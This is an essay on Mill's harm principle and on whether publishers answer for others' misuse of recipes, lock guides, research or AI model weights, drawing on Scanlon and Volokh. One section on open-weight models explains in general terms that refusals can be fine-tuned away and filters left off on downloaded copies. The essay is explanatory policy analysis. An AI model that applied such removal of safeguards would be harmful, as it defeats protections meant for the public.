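# Mill's harm principle and publishing capabilities that others may misuse

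## What is the harm principle, and why is misuse by others a hard case for it?

The harm principle is the rule in political philosophy that society may use force or pressure on a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Its classic statement is in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, a book on the limits of social power. Mill presented it as "one very simple principle" and spent much of the book on its complications. Daniel Jacobson (2000), in *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society*, credits the philosopher Joel Feinberg with coining the name in 1984.

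The principle is easy to apply when one person hits another, but much harder to apply when someone publishes a thing that does no damage until a stranger decides to do damage with it. A chemical recipe, a laboratory result or the file of numbers at the heart of an AI model can be like that. The person who published the recipe attacked no one, but the victim might not have been harmed if it had never been published.

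### What the principle covers

Mill applied the principle to both legal penalties and what he called "the moral coercion of public opinion". He thought social pressure could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because it leaves people fewer ways to escape. A crowd that sets out to punish someone for harmless conduct breaks the principle, just as a court would by fining them. But Mill accepted arguing with people, pleading with them or avoiding them, so colleagues who beg a scientist not to publish are not coercing her.

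The principle protects only people "in the maturity of their faculties". It excludes children, and also adults who need others to look after them. Mill also excluded what he called backward societies, for which he would have accepted a well-meaning despot. That passage now reads as an apology for empire. Even if others think a competent adult's choice is foolish or wrong, they have no right to prevent it for that person's own good. Mill made an exception for someone who wants to sell himself into slavery.

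Mill used "harm" in a narrower sense than we do in ordinary talk. In *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Brink interprets Mill as counting an act as harmful only if it set back important interests in which other people have rights, which excludes mere disgust and annoyance. Mill did include risk. He wrote of "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", whether to an individual or to the public, but gave no threshold for that risk. Brink supposes that the threshold should fall as the stakes rise, so a small chance of an epidemic might justify an interference that the same chance of a broken window would not.

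Mill held that harm to others is necessary for interference but not sufficient. At the start of his last chapter, he pointed out that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, yet society rightly leaves the winner alone unless they used fraud, treachery or force. In Brink's terms, Mill rejected "strong sufficiency", on which harm is always enough to justify regulation, and accepted "weak sufficiency", on which harm is a reason to regulate that other reasons can outweigh, such as that the interference may do more damage than the conduct. Jacobson thinks even weak sufficiency is too strong for opinions, because on his reading Mill did not count an opinion's harmfulness as any reason to forbid it.

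Almost anything a person does eventually affects someone else, so Mill defined the protected part of life as conduct that affects only the person himself "directly, and in the first instance". A man who drinks away his wages, for example, directly affects himself, and affects his family only through himself. Mill thought society may punish him for failing to support his children, but not for drinking. Mill therefore uses the phrase to describe conduct that society must leave alone, whereas later writers sometimes use it to test which harms count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes a harmful action as one that invades someone's rights directly and in the first instance. The difference matters a good deal to a publisher, whose act reaches the victim only through somebody else.

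Publishing doesn't fit neatly into this division anyway. Mill admitted that publishing an opinion belongs to the part of conduct that "concerns other people", but he still protected it because he thought the freedom to publish mattered almost as much as freedom of thought and rested largely on the same reasons. Jacobson quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who explains that a published opinion concerns other people because it may win a convert, who may then act on it in ways that affect third parties. The recipe raises the same problem, because a reader may use it to harm others.

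Mill also thought people could be accountable for failing to act. A person can cause evil to others "by his inaction", he wrote, and society may compel someone to testify in court, or to save a life where this is plainly their duty. But he wanted society to be much more cautious in these cases. The rule for him was that people answer for the evil they do, and he made them answer for evil they fail to prevent only as an exception.

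These examples expose an ambiguity in the principle. Someone who walks past a drowning child leaves the child no worse off than if they had stayed at home, so a law that compels rescue prevents harm without stopping the passer-by from harming anyone. Brink therefore separates two versions of the principle. The narrow version lets society restrict a person only to prevent that person from harming others, while the broad version lets it restrict a person to prevent harm to others from any source. He takes Mill's approval of rescue duties as evidence for the broad version. On that version, society has authority over a publication whenever stopping it would prevent a crime. On the narrow version, those who want to restrict the publication must show that the publisher does the harming.

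### Publisher, misuser and victim

Cases of this kind have three parties. The publisher makes a text, method, program or model public, the misuser freely chooses to use it to harm someone, and the victim is the person harmed. Suppose a locksmith posts a guide to opening a common make of lock. Thousands of people read it, most of them hobbyists or people who have lost a key, but one reader uses it to burgle a house.

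When one person hits another, a single decision leads to the injury. Whoever makes that decision usually knows whom it will hurt and has nobody else to blame, and the police can stop him without burdening bystanders. The locksmith's case differs in each of these respects. The burglar's own free and informed decision intervenes between the guide and the burglary. The locksmith never met the burglar or the householder. Taking the guide down would deprive the hobbyists as well as the burglar, and the police can instead protect the householder by catching the burglar. Legal theorists call this remote harm, meaning harm that follows from conduct only through later events, such as other people's choices.

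A locksmith who picks out a house and urges a particular burglar to rob it has joined in the crime. If he tricks an innocent reader into opening the wrong door, no free and informed choice by another person comes between his act and the harm. The hard case, by contrast, is a publisher who addresses everybody and urges nothing, when one stranger in the audience misuses what was published. Mill came closest to it with his examples of an inflammatory opinion about corn dealers and shops that sell poison.

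### Three questions about one publication

People who argue about the locksmith tend to confuse three questions: whether publishing the guide was wrong, whether others may blame the locksmith or make him pay after the burglary, and whether the state may block the guide's publication.

A publisher can do wrong by publishing even if no court should hear the case. Mill thought society should sometimes not enforce a person's responsibility to others, either because people act better when left to their own discretion or because control would produce greater evils than it prevented. In those cases, he wrote, the person's own conscience "should step into the vacant judgment seat" and judge all the more strictly because nobody else will.

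Holding the locksmith to account afterwards at least starts from known facts. There is a victim and a measurable loss, and a judge can ask what the locksmith knew at the time. He could face public criticism, damages or a prison sentence, and each needs its own justification. One can think that he should help pay for the householder's new door but that jailing him would be absurd.

When an official bans a publication in advance, no burglary has happened yet, so the official has to predict whether the publication will lead to one, and the ban applies to every reader at once. Mill treated preventing crime and punishing it as separate functions of government, and thought the preventive function far easier to abuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free speech says that a government can ban books, plays and films, but cannot make it impossible to say something and can only punish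 the speaker afterwards.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Somebody might think the guide reckless and still oppose a ban because they distrust the officials who would run it. Somebody else might want to block a very dangerous research paper without blaming its author, who had no way to foresee the danger.

### What open weights are

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. A computer adjusts the weights during training until the model performs well, so they capture what the model has learned, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put it in *Beyond the Binary*. Nearly all the expense of developing a model goes into producing its weights. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), but copying the finished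 file costs almost nothing.

Most people only use hosted models, which they reach through a website or app and which run on computers the developer controls. These users never hold the weights. The developer can watch for suspicious use, cap how much anyone uses, close an account, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), once somebody downloads a copy, the developer can no longer do any of these things to it.

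Open weights are the numbers a model learns in training, published so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Examples include Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call such models open source, usually wrongly, because most developers withhold the training data and the full training code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Developers have ordinary reasons for releasing weights. An organization can run the model on its own machines and keep sensitive records in-house, speakers of a small language can adapt it, and researchers can study how it works internally.

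Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that screen inputs and outputs. Neither protection works well once the weights are public. A filter is a separate program, so someone running their own copy of the model can leave it off. The refusals are part of the weights, but a misuser can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, in this case harmful ones. They can then share the altered copy with people who lack the skill to make one. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning for innocent purposes sometimes weakens the safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, add that running and retraining the largest models takes serious hardware and expertise, which concentrates the danger among well-resourced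 misusers.

Developers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI reported that its gpt-oss models stayed below its thresholds for high capability after it fine-tuned them for harmful ends. There is little evidence of how well such measures work against real attackers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

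A developer can release a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release, because other people will have copies. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which will stop many casual misusers, but anyone who has already downloaded it can upload it somewhere else. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it. License terms are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that the license forbade.

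A printed recipe can't be recalled either, but a model's publisher has the unusual option of hosting it instead, which gives the public much of the use without giving anyone a copy. Because release is irreversible, a government that wants to keep a particular model out of misusers' hands has to act beforehand. A fine or a lawsuit afterward may deter the next publisher, but it doesn't recover the weights already published.

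Legislators now face that choice. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites this estimate while arguing against a ban. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the US Congress had three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, one of them by requiring approval before release. That same week, the Business Software Alliance was pressing lawmakers to keep open-weight models available, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

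## What did Mill say about words and goods that others turn to harm?

Mill discussed four cases in which one person supplies words or goods and someone else acts on them: an inflammatory opinion, a defense of killing tyrants, a shop that sells poison, and a gambling house. He never discussed publishing a recipe that others could misuse, but his reasons for treating these cases differently bear on how he would have treated its publisher.

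### The corn dealer's house

Mill wrote that opinions lose their immunity when the circumstances make expressing them "a positive instigation to some mischievous act". His examples are the opinions that corn dealers starve the poor and that private property is robbery. A newspaper may print either one, but someone who shouts it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house, or hands it around the mob on a placard, may deserve punishment.

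Mill treats a placard handed to the mob the same way as a speech to it, so he was not separating print from speech. The opinion is also the same in the newspaper and before the mob, and only the situation in which people receive it changes. Newspaper readers are scattered, mostly calm, and reading about corn dealers as a class, whereas the mob is already gathered, angry, and standing at one dealer's door. A man in the mob can act at once by picking up a stone, while a newspaper reader has to make a plan and go and find a dealer, and along the way he may think better of it or hear somebody argue the other side.

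Miller, in *The Place of “The Liberty of Thought and Discussion” in On Liberty*, explains the case by this last difference. The people in the mob are too agitated to think clearly about whether to turn violent, so we can ascribe the harm to the speaker. Miller contrasts this with Mill's view of bad examples. A spendthrift whose friend copies him and goes broke hasn't harmed the friend, because she could decide for herself.

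If Miller is right, speakers are protected when another person's free and informed choice comes between their words and the harm. The locksmith with his lock guide is then protected, as the newspaper is, because the burglar reads the guide at home, buys tools, picks a street, and has plenty of time to reflect.

Commentators disagree about whether the speaker has to intend the riot. Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, thinks he does not. In the chapter on free expression, which The Victorian Web reproduces, Ten points out that Mill's speaker need not urge anybody to do anything and might just be careless or unusually stupid. Cejudo (2020), in *J. S. Mill on Artistic Freedom and Censorship*, agrees that intention is unnecessary but infers that the speaker must at least be reckless. Jacobson thinks the difference lies in what the speaker is doing, not in the danger or the intention. On his account,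 the man in front of the mob is inciting a riot by means of an assertion rather than stating an opinion, whereas Mill would leave a newspaper alone even if it printed the same opinion in the hope of political change that would ruin every corn dealer in the country.

Ten's reading faces an objection that he quotes from the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins. If the speaker's fault is only that his words are likely to cause damage, what about a book that will cause much worse damage later, or the scientific papers that made the atom bomb possible? Ten answers that Mill has to insist on immediate harm, because long-range predictions are unreliable and a delay gives other people time to argue against a dangerous opinion or take steps to avert the damage. He admits that relying on others in this way will sometimes prove too optimistic.

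The answer works better for the book than for the physics. If a book claims that corn dealers starve the poor, an economist can reply next month and some readers will change their minds, but no argument can stop a chain reaction from working. Delay does give people time to defend themselves, since householders can change their locks once they hear about the guide. But that protection depends on whether a defense exists and who can afford it, and free discussion doesn't guarantee either.

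### The tyrannicide footnote

In 1858, the British government prosecuted people for circulating the doctrine that it is lawful to kill a tyrant, but it did not persist with the cases. Mill responded in a footnote to his chapter on free discussion that people should have the fullest liberty to profess and discuss any doctrine as a matter of ethical conviction, however immoral others think it. He allowed that a government might punish someone for instigating a tyrant's murder "in a specific case", but only if an overt act had followed and there was at least a probable connection between the act and the instigation. Even then, he thought only the government under attack could legitimately punish the instigator.

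This is stricter than the corn-dealer passage, where the speaker may be punished for his words and Mill doesn't say that violence must follow. Miller finds the footnote unclear about what would count as instigation when the audience can think for itself, and about why Mill would punish the instigator afterward but not stop him beforehand.

Cejudo tries to combine the two passages into one doctrine, in which instigation requires both an overt act and a probable connection, but officials can sometimes judge the connection in advance and step in. This is not quite consistent, because an official who silences a speaker in time prevents the act that Cejudo lists as a necessary condition. It seems simpler to accept that Mill had one rule for a crowd about to turn violent and another for readers with time to think.

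Suppose the police find the locksmith's guide in the burglar's bag, with notes in the margins. The burglary is an overt act, and its connection to the guide is more than probable. But the locksmith hasn't instigated it, because he urged nobody on and picked out no house. An opinion is usually hard to connect to a crime, since people have many reasons for what they do, but a set of instructions may have an obvious connection even though its author urged nobody to commit the crime. Under Mill's rule, as under the later American test for incitement, almost no publisher of instructions would therefore be guilty of instigation.

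### The poison shop

Mill worried about people who supply the means of crime as well as those who instigate it. He discussed the suppliers in his last chapter, where he asked a different question about them.

Mill wrote that trade is "a social act" and that society has authority over it. He favored free trade because it produces cheap and good commodities, an argument separate from the one for individual liberty. But he thought that trade restrictions meant to make a particular product impossible or difficult to get do raise a question of liberty. His examples were the Maine Law (an American prohibition on alcohol), the ban on importing opium into China, and restrictions on the sale of poisons. In his view, these interfere with the liberty of the buyer, not that of the producer or seller.

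Jacobson explains the asymmetry by what each party has at stake. The seller wants a profit and can pursue it in other ways, whereas the buyer may need that particular thing for the life she has chosen. His example is a ban on selling handguns. If people have a legitimate reason to own a gun, the ban infringes their liberty to have one, but it would infringe no liberty if they could get one without buying it. If the same is true of publications, the hobbyists who would lose the lock guide have a better complaint than the locksmith.

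The sale of poisons also raises the question of how far a government may go to prevent crime. Mill had no doubt that prevention is part of its job. But he warned that almost any legitimate freedom could be described, "and fairly too", as "increasing the facilities" for some kind of wrongdoing. The description would be accurate, since roads do help getaway drivers and chemistry lessons do help poisoners. Facilitation, which means making an act easier or possible for someone else without necessarily wanting it done, is too common to justify stopping anything by itself.

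Mill held that an official or anyone else who sees a person evidently preparing a crime may step in. He thought that if people bought and used poison only for murder, the state would be right to ban its manufacture and sale. But people also want poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers affects these buyers too.

Mill would ban the sale of poison if its only use were murder, even though the shopkeeper would have killed nobody and every death would follow from a customer's free choice. So an intervening choice, which protects the newspaper, doesn't make a supplier of goods exempt from society's control. But hardly anything is used only for murder. The lock guide helps people who have lost a key, and even a paper on a lethal virus might help someone make a vaccine. Mill didn't say what to do about something with a few innocent uses and many murderous ones.

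Mill considered three milder measures for ordinary poisons, one of which was a label. The state may require the seller to mark the drug as dangerous, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. Mill led up to this with the example of an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn a man who is about to step onto it, anyone may seize him and pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If crossing is only risky, they should warn him and let him choose. A label likewise warns the buyer and leaves the choice to him. It prevents accidents, but it doesn't stop a poisoner, who already knows what he is buying.

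Mill rejected a rule that would require a doctor's certificate for every sale of poison, because this would make the poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate uses. He didn't deny that the rule might save lives.

Mill preferred to have poison sellers keep a register. He took the idea from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's phrase "preappointed evidence", meaning evidence that the law has people create at the time in case of a later dispute. Contracts work this way when the law enforces them only if they are signed and witnessed. The seller might have to record the exact time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the precise quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's answer when asked what the poison was for. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. The register would keep a murderer's name on record and take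 an honest customer only a few minutes. Mill said it was the only way he could see to obstruct the crime without significantly restricting other buyers' liberty.

The register of poison sales deters the buyer by making it likely that the police will catch him, but it doesn't make poisoning someone any harder, and it leaves the decision to him. The shopkeeper's only duty is to keep the register, so he isn't held responsible for the murder. Mill thus found a way to regulate a supplier without accusing him of anything, which is probably the chapter's most useful idea for a publisher's case.

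He could do this even if he thought that the poisoner alone causes the death, as some of his later testimony suggests. In 1871 he spoke against the Contagious Diseases Acts, which provided for compulsory examination of suspected prostitutes to protect soldiers and their wives from infection. According to *John Stuart Mill's Passage on Pimps and the Limits on Free Speech* (Tunick, 2022), Mill held that a soldier who infected his wife caused the harm, and that the prostitute did not. The soldier had knowingly taken the risk, and his wife had not. If Mill reasoned about poison in the same way, he was willing to put duties on people who cause no harm themselves. This fits the broad version of the harm principle, on which society may restrict one person to prevent harm by another.

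Jacobson's reading suggests another explanation. He thinks Mill didn't count trade regulations as infringing the seller's liberty, so Mill had no need to show that the seller does harm. This would help justify regulating a shop more than restricting an author, because Mill did care about an author's liberty to speak.

Scholars also disagree about how much the honest buyer's claim can block. According to Miller, the Mill scholar Jonathan Riley holds that buyers' rights rule out even a very beneficial ban on anything people can use without affecting others. Miller objects that people fire machine guns and throw grenades for fun, as many online videos show, so on Riley's view Mill might have to allow the sale of all arms short of weapons of mass destruction. Miller thinks Mill would first ask whether preventing harm justifies the ban, and that buyers can claim a violation of their rights only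 if the ban isn't justified. Mill's text gives Riley some support, because the only ban on poison that Mill endorses is for a poison with no innocent use. But Mill objects to restrictions because they burden innocent buyers, and some burdens are much smaller than others.

### The gambling house and the beer house

Mill next asked whether people may encourage others to do things that harm only the person who does them. He answered that, in general, people may advise others to do anything those others are allowed to do. He was less sure when the adviser makes a living from it, as a pimp or the keeper of a gambling house does.

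Mill gave arguments on both sides of whether people should be free to keep gambling houses. If gambling is permissible, making it an occupation can't turn it into a crime, and people should be as free to encourage it as others are to discourage it. Against this, the state may at least treat it as an open question whether gambling is bad, and nobody loses anything if the state keeps away people who profit from encouraging it. The state could therefore prohibit public gambling houses while letting people gamble at home or in a members' club. Mill expected such a ban to fail, but thought it might force the houses to operate so discreetly that only people who looked for them would know about them. He saw "considerable force" in the case for prohibition, but wouldn't say whether it was enough to justify "the moral anomaly" of punishing the accessory when the principal must go free.

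Tunick tries to fill the gaps in the case against the pimp. He thinks Mill most likely had two concerns, that pimps manipulate people out of deciding for themselves and that the state may counteract an immoral influence. He concludes that Mill was readier to restrict harmless speech than most commentators suppose. But this conclusion is weakly supported, because it relies on arguments that Mill set out and then declined to endorse.

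The gambling example is also less relevant to misuse than it looks. The anomaly arises because the gambler does nothing that society may forbid, so the law would jail the helper and leave the gambler unpunished. Burglary is a crime, so there is nothing anomalous about punishing a burglar together with someone who helped him, and a publisher can't take comfort from Mill's hesitation. Mill's maxim that people may recommend whatever is permissible doesn't condemn the publisher either, because it doesn't follow that people may never discuss or explain what is forbidden. The tyrannicide footnote shows that Mill thought they often may.

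Sellers of drink are a better comparison, because some of their customers go on to hurt other people. Mill would have let the state license only people of known or vouched-for respectability to sell drink for consumption on the spot, and set opening hours that made it possible to keep watch. The state could withdraw the license if breaches of the peace kept happening through the keeper's "connivance or incapacity", or if criminals used the house to plan offenses. A keeper who couldn't control his customers could therefore lose his permission to trade, but only after repeated trouble, and he would face no other penalty.

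Mill opposed limiting the number of beer houses to make drink harder to get, because this inconveniences everyone on account of the people who would abuse it, and treats working people like children. He thought a tax with that sole purpose differed from a ban only in degree. He preferred to act against known offenders. The law could punish a man for merely getting drunk if a court had already convicted him of violence while drunk. Applied to the locksmith's guide, this approach would mean forbidding a convicted burglar to carry lockpicks before taking the guide away from everybody.

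### Which example fits a published capability?

The corn-dealer case is about opinions that move people to act. The people in the mob may not have intended to attack the house before the speech helped persuade them. The customer in the poison shop already knows what he wants to do and comes for the means, as do burglars who read the lock guide. A recipe, a laboratory method or a set of model weights also mostly provides the means rather than the motive, so the poison shop is the closer model for publishing a capability. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon later built a theory of free expression around a similar distinction.

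It is an imperfect model because a recipe is also writing, and Mill gave writing special protection. How far that protection extends depends on what he meant by "discussion". Miller reports several definitions. John Skorupski takes it to mean honest dialogue between rational people seeking the truth. Piers Norris Turner adds a concern for the general good. Chris Macleod's definition is looser and covers any assertion of an opinion that could be true or false. The lock guide probably counts as discussion under Macleod's definition, since "this tool opens that lock" is true or false, but it is a poor example of dialogue. A file of model weights contains no assertions, so it is hard to see how it could count under any of the three definitions.

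A chemist sells arsenic to one customer at a time and can ask questions, while a publisher supplies everybody at once, usually without learning who they are. Arsenic also runs out, but a reader can copy a recipe for a friend and still have it. These differences undermine the register, because nobody can write down the names of everyone who reads a web page, and even a complete list of its readers would leave out the people they forwarded it to.

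A publisher could argue that if a register is impossible, and Mill rejected measures that burden honest users, then only the warning label remains. An official could reply that Mill was willing to leave poison on sale because a murderer would have to give his name, and that he never said it should stay on sale without that safeguard. The text partly supports the publisher, because Mill cites the innocent uses of poison against a ban before he brings up the register, so that objection doesn't depend on having one. But he was thinking of poison sold in packets. He didn't discuss a supply that never runs out and reaches every would-be poisoner at once, and the harm principle gives no reason to ignore that difference in scale.

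Some publishers can also keep track of who receives their material. A journal can send a sensitive method only to laboratories that ask for it, and a company that hosts an AI model instead of releasing the weights knows who holds an account. If they publish openly anyway, they can't reasonably claim that keeping records is impossible. So the objection bears on which precautions are possible and how burdensome they are. It doesn't make the corn-dealer case a better fit, because the burglar still doesn't need to be persuaded.

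### How absolute is the protection?

Scholars disagree about how strongly Mill protected expression, and a dangerous recipe is a hard case for each reading.

Jacobson thinks Mill gave absolute protection to the freedom to express any factual or normative opinion, with opinions identified by their content. Society may punish a particular utterance when its context makes it incitement, conspiracy or fraud, but it may not ban any opinion outright, however harmful. Taken literally, this protects both the lock guide and a method for making nerve gas, since both consist of factual claims, though the police could still arrest a locksmith who read his guide over the phone to a burglar at someone's door. But Jacobson's justification supports a narrower protection. He argues that people need uninhibited discussion to develop their character, their ideals and their idea of happiness, and a list of reagents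 hardly contributes to that, unlike an argument about private property. If the recipe is more like a dangerous good than an opinion, Jacobson accepts that Mill would allow precautions.

Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, compares expression to trade. Speaking and publishing are social conduct, which society may regulate but should mostly leave alone because that works best. Society may intervene when speech causes severe damage, but it may never completely ban a type of expression that a person can take in without direct and immediate harm to others. Reading a recipe harms nobody at the time, so on Riley's view the state could control how and where people publish it but could not suppress it. Riley does allow censorship of extraordinary types of expression that necessarily harm others. That exception seems not to cover even a recipe for a biological weapon,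 because most people who read it will do nothing with it. This result is uncomfortable if the same theory would not let people buy the weapon.

For Miller, most discussion lies outside society's authority because it doesn't directly harm anyone. He describes Mill's method as a two-step test, which asks first whether an interference would protect other people from harm they haven't consented to, and then whether that protection outweighs the interference's drawbacks. Interference with opinions usually fails the first step. A recipe, such as the lock guide, shows that this step can be read in two ways. Banning the guide would protect householders, so the ban seems to pass. Yet Miller also says that the first step rules out interference with conduct that doesn't directly harm others, and the locksmith doesn't directly harm anyone, because the burglar decides for himself. The two formulations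 give the same result for the corn dealer but different results for remote harm. Miller applies the test to the sale of weapons without asking whether the seller directly harms anybody, which suggests that he would let a recipe through to the second step, at least if he regarded it as a means.

Ten holds that preventing harm to others is always a relevant reason for interfering with any kind of conduct. Jacobson denies that this holds for opinions. But Ten lets society suppress an opinion only when the harm is immediate, so his rule protects nearly everything in print. It would protect a recipe that someone uses to cause harm six months later, even though one of his two reasons for the rule is that people can argue back, which they can't do with a recipe.

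Cohen-Almagor (2017), in *JS Mill's Boundaries of Freedom of Expression*, criticizes Mill's "limited discussion" of where free speech ends. The criticism is fair on this subject, since Mill wrote only a sentence about corn dealers and a footnote about tyrants, neither of which deals with instructions.

David Brink's reading is the most flexible. He weighs harm against other reasons and accepts a smaller risk as grounds for interference when the possible harm is greater, so whether a recipe may be published depends on the case. The lock guide would stay in print, because burglaries do real but limited harm and many honest people use the guide. A method for starting an epidemic might not, even if very few readers would try it.

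## Does it matter whether a publication gives people reasons or means?

In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), T. M. Scanlon asked why a state should tolerate speech that does as much damage as acts it rightly forbids. He argued that the state should protect people who persuade others to do harm, but not people who give them the means. Scanlon gave up much of the theory within a decade, but the distinction is still useful, and it leaves most published capabilities unprotected.

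### The Millian Principle

Scanlon called his central rule the Millian Principle, although he defended it differently than Mill did. It limits the reasons a government may give for restricting speech, without specifying which speech the government may restrict.

The principle rules out two justifications for restricting speech. A government may not cite the harm people would suffer by coming to hold false beliefs because of the speech. Nor may it cite the harm from acts that the speech leads to merely by convincing people that those acts are worth doing. Both limits apply even when the harm is real and would not have happened without the speech. For example, a state could not ban a pamphlet in favor of tax resistance on the ground that readers would stop paying, though it could prosecute the readers who did.

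Scanlon argued for this by asking what powers people could grant a state while still regarding themselves as autonomous, rational agents. In his fairly modest sense of the word, an autonomous person decides for himself what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. He can accept that the state may give him orders and punish him for disobeying, because he can still judge whether the orders are right. But he can't let the state withhold arguments because he might find them convincing, since he would then be forming his beliefs from evidence that someone else had selected with the conclusion in mind. This applies even to arguments for breaking the law, because he needs to hear them in order to judge whether the law deserves to be obeyed.

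The argument limits what a state may do, but Scanlon thought it "a long step" from that limit to an individual right that the state violates whenever it deprives someone of information he needs for a decision. So a reader who wants a recipe can't rely on the Millian Principle merely because the state has withheld a fact from him. He has to show that the state withheld it to control what he believes or what he thinks worth doing.

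### The inventor and the bank robber

Scanlon imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers a simple way for anyone to make nerve gas in a kitchen. He thought the law could forbid the inventor to hand out the recipe just as it could forbid him to hand out the gas. Whether or not he did it with words, the inventor would make everyone much less safe by giving most people the power to do terrible harm to one another.

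He compared the recipe with a religious tract that would make people equally unsafe by starting a civil war. He thought the danger couldn't justify suppressing the tract. The tract leads to deaths only by convincing readers that they should fight, whereas the recipe helps a reader who already wants to kill.

Scanlon found support for this in ordinary ideas about legal responsibility. Suppose one adult gives another arguments for robbing a particular bank, and the second adult robs it. Scanlon thought the law could not rightly hold the adviser responsible unless he had also supplied the combination of the safe. The robber judges the arguments for himself, and his judgment supersedes the adviser's contribution. But if the adviser supplied the combination, the robber can open the safe because of what he was told, however carefully he thinks about the robbery.

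The robber chooses freely in both versions of the story, so his free choice can't be what protects the adviser in the first. Scanlon argues that an argument affects the crime only through the robber's judgment, while the combination also makes the crime easier. He makes exceptions for speakers who give orders, make threats or advise someone who isn't competent to judge, such as a child. These exceptions fit Miller's explanation of why Mill would punish the speaker outside the corn dealer's house.

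The inventor example shows that a government may count the harm that a recipe makes possible, but not that this harm is always enough to justify a ban. Scanlon (2011), in *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, recalled that his early theory also required any restriction allowed by the Millian Principle to strike a proper balance between the value of that kind of expression and other social goods, leave people with fair access to the means of expression, and respect special rights, particularly political ones.

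The harm from publishing a recipe for making nerve gas in a kitchen clearly outweighs the benefit. The locksmith's guide also gives people means, so a government may count the burglaries it makes possible as a reason to ban it, but must also count the help it gives people who are locked out of their homes. A government could therefore accept Scanlon's whole argument and still allow the guide to stay in print.

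### When the same words do both

In *Scanlon's “A Theory of Freedom of Expression”* (2012), notes for an MIT OpenCourseWare course on philosophy of law, the lecturer asks whether telling a robber about a bank's lax security gives her a reason or a means. It seems to give her both, because it makes this bank more attractive than others and helps her get in. The lecturer also asks why Scanlon's second clause doesn't protect someone who supplies the combination of the safe, since having it makes a robber more likely to think the robbery worth attempting.

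Scanlon's principle discounts a harm when its connection with the speech "consists merely in" the speaker's having convinced someone. Giving a robber the combination to a bank's safe does more than convince. A rough test is whether the words would still help someone who had already decided to act. News of the bank's lax security would help a robber who had made that decision, but a lecture on bankers' greed would not.

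By this test, much respectable writing supplies means. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2005) studies communication that makes it easier or safer for some of its audience to commit crimes or other legal wrongs, or to get away with them, whether or not the speaker intends this. His examples include bomb manuals, a newspaper naming a witness, and a driver flashing his lights to warn others of a speed trap.

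Volokh gives a reason to worry about information that helps people commit crimes, and it doesn't depend on autonomy. A typical criminal needs the desire and the ability to commit a crime, and usually must also believe he can avoid being caught, or not care if he is. Speech in favor of crime affects the desire, mostly over a long time, during which other people can argue back. Information such as how to build a bomb can supply the ability at once, and later argument can't remove that knowledge.

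But Volokh also points out that most of this material is dual-use, meaning it has both harmful and valuable uses, and that the distributor usually can't tell which readers will use it in which way. People have made bombs and drugs with the help of chemistry textbooks, which students also need. Scanlon's distinction can't separate the textbook from the inventor's recipe, because both supply means. They differ in how much harm one reader could do, how much skill that reader would have to add, and how much everyone else would lose if the publication disappeared. A government has to consider these differences when it weighs the harm, after it has established that the harm may count.

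Crime novels also give some readers the means to commit crimes, although their authors mostly want to entertain. Frederick Forsyth's *The Day of the Jackal* describes a way to get a false passport. Volokh cites a newspaper report that the book inspired the British politician John Stonehouse, who obtained a passport in a dead man's name and faked his own drowning. Under the Millian Principle, a government could count Stonehouse's use of the method against the novel, but not the book's influence on a reader who learned nothing useful from it and came away thinking that an assassin's life was worth living. Even so, one person's use of the method is a poor reason to ban the novel, especially when officials can improve their passport checks.

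Reports of security flaws are harder to judge, because the details that warn owners also help intruders. An author could publish the warning and leave out the method, but Volokh thinks this would often make the warning less convincing, because other experts couldn't check it and the manufacturer could dismiss it. After people publicized that a Bic pen could open certain Kryptonite bicycle locks, the company at first insisted the locks were still a deterrent and only later offered to exchange them for free. Volokh once published a way for HP 3000 users with one special privilege to obtain a higher one in three commands. He suspected that many system managers wouldn't believe in the danger until they saw how easy it was, but he has never been positive that he was right to give the details.

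Instructions for defeating a security system are also evidence of its flaws. Two researchers described how to make dummy fingers that would fool fingerprint scanners. Some of the scanners' makers had claimed that their products could detect a fake. The method could be used for fraud, but it was also the best argument against relying on the scanners. Volokh adds that silence about a system's flaws can reassure the public only if experts are free to report them. A ban on publishing such methods would therefore make it harder for people, including those who would never read a technical paper, to judge the system for themselves.

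Scanlon could reply that the government is trying to prevent fraud, not to control anyone's opinion of scanners, so it isn't appealing to a reason the Millian Principle forbids. This seems to be the right reading of the principle. But people lose the same evidence whatever the government's reason was, and an autonomous person has reason to mind. A government that takes Scanlon's argument seriously should at least count that loss as a reason against the ban.

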